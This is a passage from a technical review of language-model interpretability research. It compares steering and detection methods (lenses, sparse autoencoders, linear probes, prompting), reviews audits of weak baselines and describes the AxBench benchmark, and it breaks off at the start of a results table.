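Two of the four were SAEs and linear probes. The other two, the logit lens and the tuned lens, use the matrix from the model's last step, which converts activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix at an earlier layer to see which tokens the model would predict at that point. The tuned lens does the same after applying a learned correction to the activations. To steer with a lens, the researchers raised the score of a token such as "coffee" and used an approximate inverse of the matrix to turn the scores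 back into activations.

They chose ten topics, including chess, snow and yoga, and wrote 210 open-ended prompts that could plausibly lead to any of them, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" An intervention counted as a success if the topic's word or phrase appeared in the output. Llama3.1-8b judged coherence, meaning grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Human raters scored 100 outputs per model without knowing their source, and the correlations between their scores and the judge's ranged from 0.71 to 0.94.

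The researchers couldn't compare steering factors directly, because the same number means different things for different methods. They measured the size of the edit relative to the original activations instead:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}}' - \mathbf{x} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert}$$

Here **x** is the original activation vector and **x̂**′ is the edited one. They also plotted coherence against success, so a method could not outperform the others by repeating the word "yoga".

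The two lenses generally did best of the four. The logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%, with coherence within one point of the unsteered average. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits to reach reasonable success rates. Prompting, which consisted of simply asking the model to talk about the topic, had a better trade-off between success and coherence than all of them. Limiting outputs to 30 tokens lowered prompting's success rate, which approached 100% in longer outputs. The researchers could not test prompting on GPT2-small, which was not trained to follow instructions.

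The lenses' lead over the SAEs is less convincing than prompting's lead over all the other methods. Steering counted as a success only if the text contained a particular word, which favours the logit lens because it works by raising the score of that word's token. Bhalla and colleagues also discarded the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct, which Templeton and colleagues did not. On Gemma2-2b, this moved the activations by 38% of their length before any steering. The unedited reconstructions still produced text about as coherent as the normal model's, so discarding this part mostly affects the comparison of methods by edit size. Bhalla and colleagues blame wrong feature labels for much of the SAEs' poor results. For example, one feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes responded to beans.

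A smaller test on Gemma2-2b and Llama3-8b used three broader targets: religious speech, gendered language and replying in French. Prompting was again generally best, with its largest lead on French. The logit lens could not be applied to French because no single token represents that target. No other method did consistently well across the targets and models.

### Trained SAEs against partly random ones

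Korznikov and colleagues asked how much of an SAE's score depends on what it has learned. They built three controls by restricting either its encoder (the directions that read features) or its decoder (the directions that write them back):

- **Frozen Decoder:** the decoder's directions stay at random values, and the encoder learns to make the best of them.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** each direction may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
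- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's directions stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They trained everything on the same 500 million tokens, in the same order and with the same settings. Each SAE took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, so adding all three controls to a paper takes about 36 GPU-hours per SAE. The table gives their results for one common design, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three random seeds. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. The other columns give two SAEBench metrics, sparse probing (with one feature or five) and RAVEL (here called causal editing).

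| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

According to the abstract, the controls match trained SAEs in probing (0.69 against 0.72), causal editing (0.73 against 0.72) and automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). Each control score comes from whichever control did best on that metric. The 0.69 is from the Frozen Decoder and the 0.73 is from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and neither does well on both probing and causal editing. This is selective reporting in favour of the baseline, and it inflates the baseline's results in the same way that selective reporting can inflate a method's.

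Results in an appendix are more mixed. Across two SAE designs, three layers in two models and five versions of the controls, the trained SAE was significantly better than the control in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Many of the comparisons without a significant advantage involved the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which trained SAEs significantly outperformed in only two of six comparisons on probing and none of six on editing. Against the other controls, they were significantly better in 19 of 24 on probing and 20 of 24 on editing. With three seeds per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

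The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the least random of the controls. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so training can give a "nearly random" direction a similarity to a concept about thirty times higher than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the constrained directions have practically no chance of lining up exactly with a given concept, but exact alignment may not be necessary. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, compared with about 0.55 for fully frozen directions.

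A score of 0.55 is also close to the roughly 0.5 that an edit that does nothing should get, because the editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others. On Llama-3-8B, one control collapsed in training, explaining none of the variance and scoring 0.50 on probing, which is chance. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same design. At that layer, and at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so the test could hardly have distinguished good features from bad ones.

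That supports the researchers' main conclusion better than their headline figures do. They present the work as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on SAEs, and a metric on which a broken SAE scores nearly as well as a working one is a poor basis for claims about either. In the Frozen Encoder control, which randomizes how features are read, about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5. A paper that showed only the best few of these features would look much like a paper about a trained SAE.

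Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether four SAE designs could recover known directions from artificial activations. Each activation was the sum of, on average, 20 of 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions occurred far more often than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding most of the directions that produced them. The artificial directions occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts, so these percentages may not carry over to language models.

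### How often papers make comparisons

Most explainability papers claim to compare their work with existing methods. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, collected 617 papers from six editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR between 2023 and 2025. They had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claims. On average, 77% of the papers claimed a new method as their main contribution, and 74% claimed to benchmark against existing methods. The share claiming to benchmark ranged from 69% to 82% across the six conferences, and was about 65% in smaller samples from a computer vision conference and a language processing conference.

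The two averages imply that between about 66% and 96% of the method papers made a comparison. The lower figure holds if every paper without a new method also made one, and the higher figure holds if none did.

These figures are rough. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 69% to 97%. They spread those checks over all 20 questions, so they can hardly have tested the one about benchmarking. That question also presents comparing with existing methods and introducing something completely distinct from them as alternatives, but some papers do both. Most importantly for weak baselines, the question covers only existing interpretability methods, so a paper that compares five kinds of SAE but never tries a prompt or a word count would get a "yes".

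Nobody appears to have audited the quality of baselines across interpretability. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) did this for another field in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. They examined research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related physics, and found 82 articles that compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. In 76 of these, researchers claimed that machine learning was faster.

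McGreivy and Hakim counted a comparison as fair only if it was made at equal accuracy or equal running time and used an efficient standard method for the equation in question. The first condition matters because standard software also runs faster if the user accepts a coarser answer. Of the 76 articles that reported beating a standard method, 60 (79%) failed at least one condition, 14 met both, and two were doubtful. The articles that met both tended to report smaller gains.

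They then reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. The most cited article had reported a speed-up of about 1,000 times, which fell to 7 times. The second most cited had reported a speed-up of 24 times, but its network was ten times slower than the stronger baseline. The ten comparisons came mainly from highly cited articles on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

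In the same audit, McGreivy and Hakim looked for reporting bias. Of 232 randomly chosen abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. They also compared the 76 winning articles with 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a technique that experts know to be slower than standard software for these problems. Speed relative to standard methods appeared in the abstracts of 80% of the winning articles and 8% of the others.

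The way the samples were chosen partly explains that contrast. Articles could enter the winning group only if they compared speed somewhere, while articles in the other group did not have to. Only seven of the 60 articles on the slower technique compared speed at all, but five of those seven (71%) did so in the abstract, close to the winning group's 80%. This suggests that researchers with a slow method usually leave the comparison out altogether, though some may have had no interest in speed.

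The 79% figure does not apply to interpretability, where the baselines and the researchers' expertise are different, but the two rules transfer more easily. Comparing steering methods at equal coherence, as Bhalla and colleagues did, is like comparing solvers at equal accuracy, and including a competently written prompt as a baseline is like using efficient standard software.

### Is prompting a fair rival?

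Jørgensen and Hansen object that the prompting baseline can seem unfair because developers trained these models to follow instructions. It compares a steering vector built from a few hundred sentences with a skill that took a large training effort to create. The GPT2-small result supports their objection, since that model had no such training and there was no prompting baseline to run.

The objection matters little to someone choosing a tool, because the developers have already done the training and the user only has to write a sentence to benefit from it. Jørgensen and Hansen accept this. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production. A prompt is a fair baseline whenever a paper recommends its method for controlling models that people can also instruct. The objection is stronger for models without instruction training, or where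 a user cannot rely on the model to follow instructions.

The choice of tool can still depend on what one measures. In the experiment with round objects, prompting gave more correct answers than DiffMean, SAEs and task vectors for both size and kind. Studdiford and colleagues also used each model's answers to map which objects it treats as similar, and compared these maps with ones made from human answers. Prompting produced more human-like maps for kind, but had no reliable advantage for size.

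Prompting is mostly the wrong baseline for testing whether a method has found something real inside the model. Suppose that strengthening a coffee feature raises the share of outputs about coffee from 1% to 60%, while random pushes of the same size leave it at 1%. The feature then has a specific effect that matches its label, even if a prompt would have reached 95%. Jørgensen and Hansen value steering for this reason. A label may reflect quirks of the texts that researchers used to find it, and an intervention can check the label without relying on those texts alone.

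They go further and say that successful steering would confirm the "ground truth" label of a feature. The results from the partly random SAEs are a reason for caution. In the RAVEL test, researchers train a mask that selects which features to change. With 73,728 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, even poor directions may combine into a useful edit. Clamping a single feature leaves less room for this. In either case, an effect counts as evidence about the learned feature only if random directions fail to produce it under the same search and tuning.

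Prompting's one use in this second kind of inquiry is to check whether the model has the ability at all. If steering toward French fails but a prompt gets fluent French, the model can write French, and the problem is the vector or its settings. If the prompt fails too, the model may lack the ability, and the failed steering is weak evidence about the method.

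## Sparse autoencoder probes against probes on raw activations

To be useful for detection, probes on SAE features have to beat linear probes on raw activations. They seem to be at a disadvantage, because the SAE's reconstruction leaves out some of what the activations contain. Researchers still had reason to expect them to win when labelled examples are few, some labels are wrong, or the examples differ from the texts the classifier will later be used on.

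The reason is overfitting. In Gemma-2-9B, the model behind most of the results below, an activation vector has 3,584 coordinates. A linear classifier with that many weights can reproduce any labelling of up to 3,585 texts, even a random one, unless their activations happen to line up in some special way. Perfect accuracy on the training texts is therefore weak evidence that the probe has found the concept, since it may rely on accidental patterns, such as the positive examples ending in a full stop. If an SAE has a feature for the concept, a classifier that can use only that feature and a few others has fewer ways to fit such patterns.

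### How the two probes differ

Both probes begin in the same way. A researcher runs the model on each labelled text and keeps the activation vector **x** at one layer, often for the last token only. A dense probe is an ordinary linear probe, which uses every coordinate of **x**:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b)$$

Here σ converts any number to a probability, and *b* is a learned offset. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

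A sparse SAE probe needs two more steps. First, the SAE's encoder converts **x** into feature strengths *f*ᵢ(**x**), perhaps 16,000 of them, most of which are zero. The researcher then averages each feature over the positive texts and over the negative texts, and keeps the *k* features whose averages differ most:

$$S = \underset{i}{\text{top-}k}\;\Big|\,\text{mean}\,f_i(\mathbf{x}^{+}) - \text{mean}\,f_i(\mathbf{x}^{-})\Big|, \qquad p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i \in S} v_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x})\Big)$$

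The selection rule applies the DiffMean calculation to features. With *k* = 16, the classifier learns 17 parameters instead of 3,585. But choosing the 16 features also uses the labels, which restores some of the classifier's capacity to overfit.

### The test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. These range from easy tasks, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. The researchers used publicly available SAEs and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

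The researchers gave the baselines as much care as the new method. Besides logistic regression (the dense probe above), they trained four classifiers on raw activations: logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each classifier, they chose among ten hyperparameter settings using validation data. For the SAE probes, they used only logistic regression, with 16 or 128 features from SAEs of three sizes.

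The main test simulates choosing a method without seeing the test data. The researchers picked the baseline with the best validation AUROC and recorded its AUROC on the test set. They then added the SAE probes to the candidates, chose again, and measured how much the test score changed. This method, which they call the "quiver of arrows", rules out trying many SAEs and reporting only the best test score.

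With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets. Choosing the SAE probes on those datasets slightly lowered the average test score, so they were not really better. The researchers had expected little from SAEs under such easy conditions, so they then tested four harder ones.

| Condition | What changed | How they compared methods | Result for SAE probes |
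|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | choice on validation data | no average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | choice on validation data | no average gain |
| Label noise | up to half the training labels flipped | one SAE probe against logistic regression | no average gain |
| Changed test texts | 8 datasets with translated or altered test texts | one SAE probe against logistic regression | often worse |

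In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembles the test data, so choosing a method by its validation score would make little sense. With very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores. The researchers broke these ties in favour of SAE probes, but the average on small datasets still did not improve. The Llama results were similar, apart from a few datasets on which SAEs did well. Performance rose slightly across eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant.

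Two design choices could have biased the result in opposite directions. The researchers picked the layer where the baselines did best, which favours the baselines. They picked the SAEs and values of *k* by average test score under normal conditions, which leaks a little test information in the SAEs' favour.

The "living room" dataset shows how an SAE probe can fail. One feature detected the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the test texts into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature's label, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", does not indicate that the feature is specific to English.

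### From a hopeful post to a negative paper

The team had started with a two-week project and a blog post covering about 60 datasets. They reported that SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of cases across datasets and training sizes, and in 35% of cases with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the training labels flipped, SAE probes won on more than 40% of datasets. The team concluded in the post that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, but reached the opposite conclusion in the paper.

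A 27% win rate is consistent with the paper's averages. According to the post, SAE probes had the largest margins on small training sets, both when they won and when they lost. Such a method helps only if users know in advance which datasets suit it, and the quiver test showed that users could not tell this from validation scores. The reversal on label noise is harder to explain because the post used an SAE with about a million features and the paper used one with 16,000, so it is unclear which change removed the advantage.

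Three other apparent advantages shrank when the researchers looked for a stronger baseline. The first was an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that SAE probes slightly outperform dense ones at detecting biology-related misuse. Those researchers took each feature's maximum over all the tokens in a text, so the probe could notice a concept anywhere in it. They did the same to each raw coordinate for the baseline. But a single raw coordinate has no particular meaning, and its maximum is not very informative. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to:

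$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{q}}}{\sum_s e^{\mathbf{x}_s \cdot \mathbf{q}}}$$

The vector **q** sets how much weight each token gets, and **v** acts as an ordinary probe. SAE probes that used only the last token had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking maximums over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, and adding the new baseline cut it to 8.7%. These are one, nine and four of the 46 datasets in the paper's results table (60 in the text), so the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is a difference of five datasets. Plain logistic regression had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on 21 of the 46, which left SAE probes almost no room to improve on it there.

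The second case was a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. The best SAE feature separated them with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers looked at the last characters and found a flaw in the dataset that the SAE had exposed, which was that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. They could have found this flaw without the SAE, because the ordinary logistic regression probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over millions of tokens of general text.

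The third was CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including some that CoLA marks as correct, such as "He will can go". The researchers found similar labelling errors with logistic regression. A quarter of the CoLA labels they checked were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models. On those sentences, the single feature was more accurate than either probe.

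That last result is weaker than it looks. With only two labels, a classifier is right on a mislabelled sentence exactly when it disagrees with CoLA. Random guessing would therefore score 50% on these sentences, while a probe that had learned CoLA's labels perfectly would score zero. Over all the sentences, the single feature and both probes were about equally accurate when judged against the language models' vote. The feature must therefore have made more errors than the probes on correctly labelled sentences, roughly offsetting its advantage on the mislabelled ones.

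### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted the results of a similar project. They wanted a task that mattered outside interpretability, so they chose detecting harmful user requests to a chatbot. They expected dense probes to do better on familiar data and sparse SAE probes to hold up better on unfamiliar data.

For training, they used harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. They wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusal. They also made harmful-looking requests harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 out-of-distribution test examples came from other collections and used jailbreaks and harmless rewrites absent from training, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

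The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set well. Probes on five features closed most of the gap with the dense probe on familiar data, and probes on about 20 fitted the training set. But these probes lost more accuracy than the dense probe on the unfamiliar data, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

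Another experiment tested the effect of using an SAE separately from the effect of using few features. The researchers trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on the number of features. The SAE had discarded information that hardly mattered on familiar test data, where this probe was only 0.0018 worse than the probe on raw activations, but mattered more on the unfamiliar data, where it was 0.048 worse, or 0.039 after the further training on chat data. A drop of 0.048 means that the probe on the reconstruction misorders roughly 50 of every 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, compared with about one for the probe on raw activations.

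SAEs did help in preparing the data. One of the SAE features that best separated the two training datasets responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the main experiment. The dense probe therefore benefited from data cleaned with the SAE's help, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge biases the comparison somewhat against SAEs.

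After this project, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. They based the decision on this experiment, on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, on the results of AxBench, where simple methods beat SAEs at both detection and steering, and on a study in which SAEs did poorly at removing hazardous knowledge. These negative results are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both probing studies.

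### Does sparse probing test the SAE?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is a question about classification. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few concepts. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE, which split activations into understandable features with nothing missing, might not produce probes that generalise much better than dense ones. Smith and colleagues had already written that they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should do better.

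Marks's argument works well against the sparse probes but much less well against the test on reconstructions, which set no limit on the number of features. A perfect SAE's reconstruction would equal the activations, so the two dense probes would be identical. The difference of 0.048 therefore shows that something was missing from these SAEs.

Nanda answered that SAEs should help with tasks people care about, and that if linear probes detect harmful requests and SAEs don't, that counts against SAEs whatever the cause. Nanda would have accepted a slightly worse score, but thought a large gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. The two researchers disagree more about the purpose of SAEs than about the data.

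Marks also proposed a fairer test, in which a person reads the feature labels and decides which features a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried a similar test on three of the datasets with changed test texts. They had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight features by how relevant their labels seemed, then dropped the least relevant. The AUROC rose by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets, a small part of what the probes had lost. On the "living room" dataset, the feature that o1 ranked last, labeled as laboratory equipment, was the best of the eight on the French texts. Either the label was wrong or the test texts had a quirk of their own, and both possibilities are a problem for selecting features by their labels.

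According to Marks, the strongest setting for interpretability is one where nobody has data that isolates the unwanted concept. Suppose every nurse in a training set is a woman and every professor is a man. A classifier trained on this data may learn gender instead of profession. With an SAE, a researcher could delete the features whose labels mention gender. An ordinary probe for gender would need labelled examples that separate gender from profession, which the researcher doesn't have. Marks and others demonstrated the SAE method in 2024, but Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well on the same task.

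A commenter on Kantamneni et al. pointed out that a concept might correspond to a few clean features at one layer and be spread across many at another. Using layer 20 for every dataset would then hurt sparse probes most, because a dense probe can combine many weak signals. The commenter suggested comparing all the methods at several layers. Someone replied in the same discussion that the point was correct in principle but unlikely to make a big difference. Nobody in the exchange had run the experiment, which would be easy to add.

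A commenter on the DeepMind post raised the other objection, that the labels reflect the researchers' idea of harm, while an SAE is supposed to find the model's own. The model's concept might match the dataset's labels most of the time but differ in the cases that determine the test's result. On this view, a better experiment would be to predict something the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request.

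*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) supports separating the idea of sparse features from the SAEs that researchers currently train. It examines new combinations of familiar concepts. In a toy example with three concepts, the training data pairs the first with the second and the second with the third, and the test pairs the first with the third. SAEs failed to recover the concepts in the new combination, even with full supervision, but sparse coding succeeded. Sparse coding is an older technique that searches for the best small set of features separately for each input, whereas an SAE applies one fixed encoder to all inputs. This suggests that the encoder may be the weak part, although a toy example cannot show how much of the gap on real models it explains. Linear probes also failed on new combinations when there were more concepts than activation coordinates.

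### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), the most developed defence of SAEs, accepts the probing results. It argues that detection and steering both start from a concept that someone has already named, so a supervised method can target that concept directly and unsurprisingly wins. SAEs should be useful when the concept is the answer to the question, as in "What makes people click on a headline?"

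Unreliable features also do less harm in such work than in detection. Suppose an SAE suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, but its protest feature misses half of those headlines. The feature would be a bad protest detector, but a researcher can still test the suggestion without it, by having people or a language model label every headline for protests.

The accidental finds in the two probing studies partly support this. They are discoveries, and a simple baseline could match at least some of them. But Kantamneni and colleagues worked out how to find the punctuation problem with a baseline after they had already learned from the SAE what to look for. They also note that a single probe reveals only the most important pattern, while an SAE can reveal many separate ones. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone.

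Peng and colleagues rely on two main examples. The first is HypotheSAEs, a 2025 method that trains an SAE on numerical representations of texts, picks the features that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and turns their labels into hypotheses. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and human raters found them more helpful. Rajiv Movva led the work on HypotheSAEs and shares first authorship of the position paper, so this was not a neutral comparison. In the second example, Anthropic researchers used a close relative of SAEs to study a model writing a rhyming couplet. They found a "rabbit" feature active before the model began the line that ends in "rabbit", and confirmed by intervention that the model was planning its rhyme. This is good evidence for the finding, but it does not show that another method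 would have missed it.

More direct comparisons have since given mixed results. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025, with Nanda again a co-author) used SAE features to find differences between the outputs of language models, and compared this with asking another language model to describe the differences. When the paper compared many models at once, the SAE's hypotheses were valid more often than the baselines' and covered more of the differences. With only two models, they were valid about as often, and their coverage was similar or slightly worse. The SAE also needed fewer tokens, which matters when reusing the same outputs in many comparisons.

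*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) then studied the case of two models. Its baseline uses a language model to note the differences between each pair of answers, then groups similar notes and summarises each group as one hypothesis. An LLM judge checks the hypotheses against pairs of answers. The competitiveness claimed in the title is consistent with what Jiang and colleagues had already found for two models, and does not bear on their advantage with many models.

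A stronger challenge comes from ExperiGen, an agent system introduced in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), in which a language model proposes hypotheses and tests them by running code. It was the most accurate method in nine of ten comparisons, with relative gains of 6–17% over earlier hypothesis generators, including HypotheSAEs. Some of its hypotheses depended on how a comment ranked against others in the same thread, which a feature computed from one comment at a time cannot express. The inventors of ExperiGen ran the comparisons, so the results call for the same caution as those favouring HypotheSAEs.

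When an SAE method beats a language model at this task, the language model's prompt may have been under-tuned. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this by varying its baseline, a prompt that gives a language model a sample of texts from each collection and asks for the differences. Raising the sample from 25 texts to 100 did not consistently improve the results, and neither did switching from GPT-4.1 to the newer GPT-5.4. A larger prompt therefore does not seem to be what the baseline lacks. But even 100 texts may be a small part of a collection that an SAE, or an agent that runs code, can process in full.

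## AxBench: design and results

The probing studies tested detection on texts that other people had labelled. AxBench generates its own examples, so it can cover many more concepts and test steering on the same concepts. Wu and colleagues released it in January 2025 because no existing benchmark compared steering methods with one another and with prompting. Earlier steering tests had covered a few tasks or made the model continue a fixed opening. AxBench gives the model ordinary instructions and tests whether a steering method can make it include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers.

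### From a feature label to 144 examples

The concepts are feature labels from GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives "terms related to apple trees" as an example. For the original benchmark, Wu and colleagues sampled a separate list of 500 labels for each of four layers, 2,000 labels in all. The layers are 10 and 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters) and 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B (about 9 billion).

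GPT-4o-mini then turns each label into training data. It first classifies the concept as ordinary text, code or mathematics, so that a concept about syntax errors is paired with programming questions. The researchers draw 72 instructions from that genre, and GPT-4o-mini answers each one while working in the concept. The 72 negative examples use instructions from all three genres (70% text, 15% code and 15% mathematics), which the model to be steered answers normally. Different concepts share these negative examples to save money. Each example costs less than $0.00006, so the data for all 2,000 labels would cost under $18 even without sharing.

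In this recipe, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a method can separate them partly by style. It can also separate some of them by genre. If the concept is syntax errors, all the positive examples are about code, but only about 15% of the negative ones are. A DiffMean vector built from these examples would point partly toward code in general and partly toward GPT-4o-mini's style.

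The detection test also includes hard negatives, which are texts that make such shortcuts less useful. GPT-4o-mini lists phrases related to the concept, keeps those with more than one meaning, and writes answers that use them in a sense that should not count as the concept. For the Golden Gate Bridge, a hard negative might be an answer about the card game bridge.

GPT-4o-mini also writes the hard negatives, so its style doesn't distinguish them from the positive examples. If half of the negative test texts were hard, a classifier that recognised only GPT-4o-mini's style would rank positives above all the easy negatives but above the hard ones only half the time, by chance, for an AUROC of 0.75. The training data contains no hard negatives, so a method can't learn from examples to reject them.

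### The methods

Most of the methods assign each concept a single vector **w**, which detects and steers in the way described earlier. A text's detection score is the highest dot product at any of its tokens, and steering takes place at one layer. Besides DiffMean and linear probes, Wu and colleagues tested three other ways of finding **w**:

- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** takes the direction along which activations on the positive examples vary most.
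- **Linear artificial tomography (LAT)** pairs up activations at random, computes the difference within each pair, and takes the main direction of those differences.
- **A supervised steering vector (SSV)** comes from training. The researchers add **w** to the activations and adjust it until the model is as likely as possible to produce the positive responses.

PCA and LAT have a weakness here because PCA uses only the positive examples, and LAT does not use information about which member of a pair is positive. If texts that mention apple trees vary most in length or tone, the main direction of variation will have little to do with apple trees.

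Wu and colleagues also introduced a method of their own, rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), which trains one vector for both tasks. It scores each token with *a*ᵢ = ReLU(**h**ᵢ · **w**), then adds **w** to every activation in proportion to the average of the *k* highest scores:

$$\mathbf{h}_i \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top-}k} a_j\Big)\,\mathbf{w}$$

Training rewards the model for producing the positive responses under this edit and penalises the scores of all tokens outside the top *k*. The vector therefore has to respond to the concept at a few tokens and make the model write about it. Once trained, it works the same way as a DiffMean vector.

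The fine-tuning methods are more flexible than steering vectors. They include full fine-tuning, LoRA and LoReFT. LoReFT leaves the weights unchanged and learns a small edit to the activations of the prompt's tokens. This edit depends on the activations, whereas a steering vector is always the same. AxBench applied LoRA and LoReFT at four layers, so they had more parameters than the single vectors and acted in more places.

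For the SAE, Wu and colleagues took the feature whose label supplied the concept and used its reading direction for detection and its writing direction for steering. In the main tests they added the writing direction to the activations, whereas Anthropic had clamped the feature for Golden Gate Claude. For a second version, SAE-A, they ignored the feature labels and searched the whole dictionary for the feature that best separated the 144 training examples, which gave the SAE access to the same data as its competitors.

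Every method except the plain SAE receives the label, either in its prompt or through training examples that a model wrote to match the label. The judge also grades outputs against the label. If a label misdescribes its feature, the other methods still steer toward the concept being graded, while the SAE steers toward something else. The concept list does favour SAEs in one respect, because it contains only concepts for which someone believed the SAE had a feature.

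### How an output gets its score

For each concept, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public set for testing chat models. They generated answers of at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, at each of several steering factors. They used five of the instructions to find the factor with the best average score, and reported that factor's score on the other five. (They describe the procedure concept by concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen understood them to have used a single factor for all features.)

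Five outputs are a small sample for choosing a factor. Suppose a feature produces a usable answer 20% of the time at its best factor. The chance that all five answers at that factor fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and a worse factor that happened to produce one usable answer would then be chosen. The split prevents this from inflating the reported score, but the method is still left with a poor setting. Prompting has no steering factor, so it doesn't run this risk.

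GPT-4o-mini is the judge, and it gives each answer the three ratings from 0 to 2, for concept, relevance and fluency. An answer about repairing a bicycle that brings in apple trees smoothly but covers only part of the repair, in slightly clumsy English, might get 2, 1 and 1. The harmonic mean of these ratings is

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{1}} = \frac{3}{2.5} = 1.2$$

A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions apple trees would get 0, 2 and 2. An ordinary average would give both answers 1.33, but the harmonic mean gives this one 0. An unsteered model therefore scores close to zero on most concepts, even when its answers are fluent and relevant.

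The only possible scores are 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. Since nothing falls between 0 and 1, a small change in one rating can change the score a lot. If the judge overlooks a brief mention of apple trees in an otherwise perfect answer and rates the concept 0 instead of 1, the score drops from 1.5 to 0.

### Steering results

The table gives each method's average over the four model–layer combinations.

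| Method | What it changes | Average steering score (0–2) |
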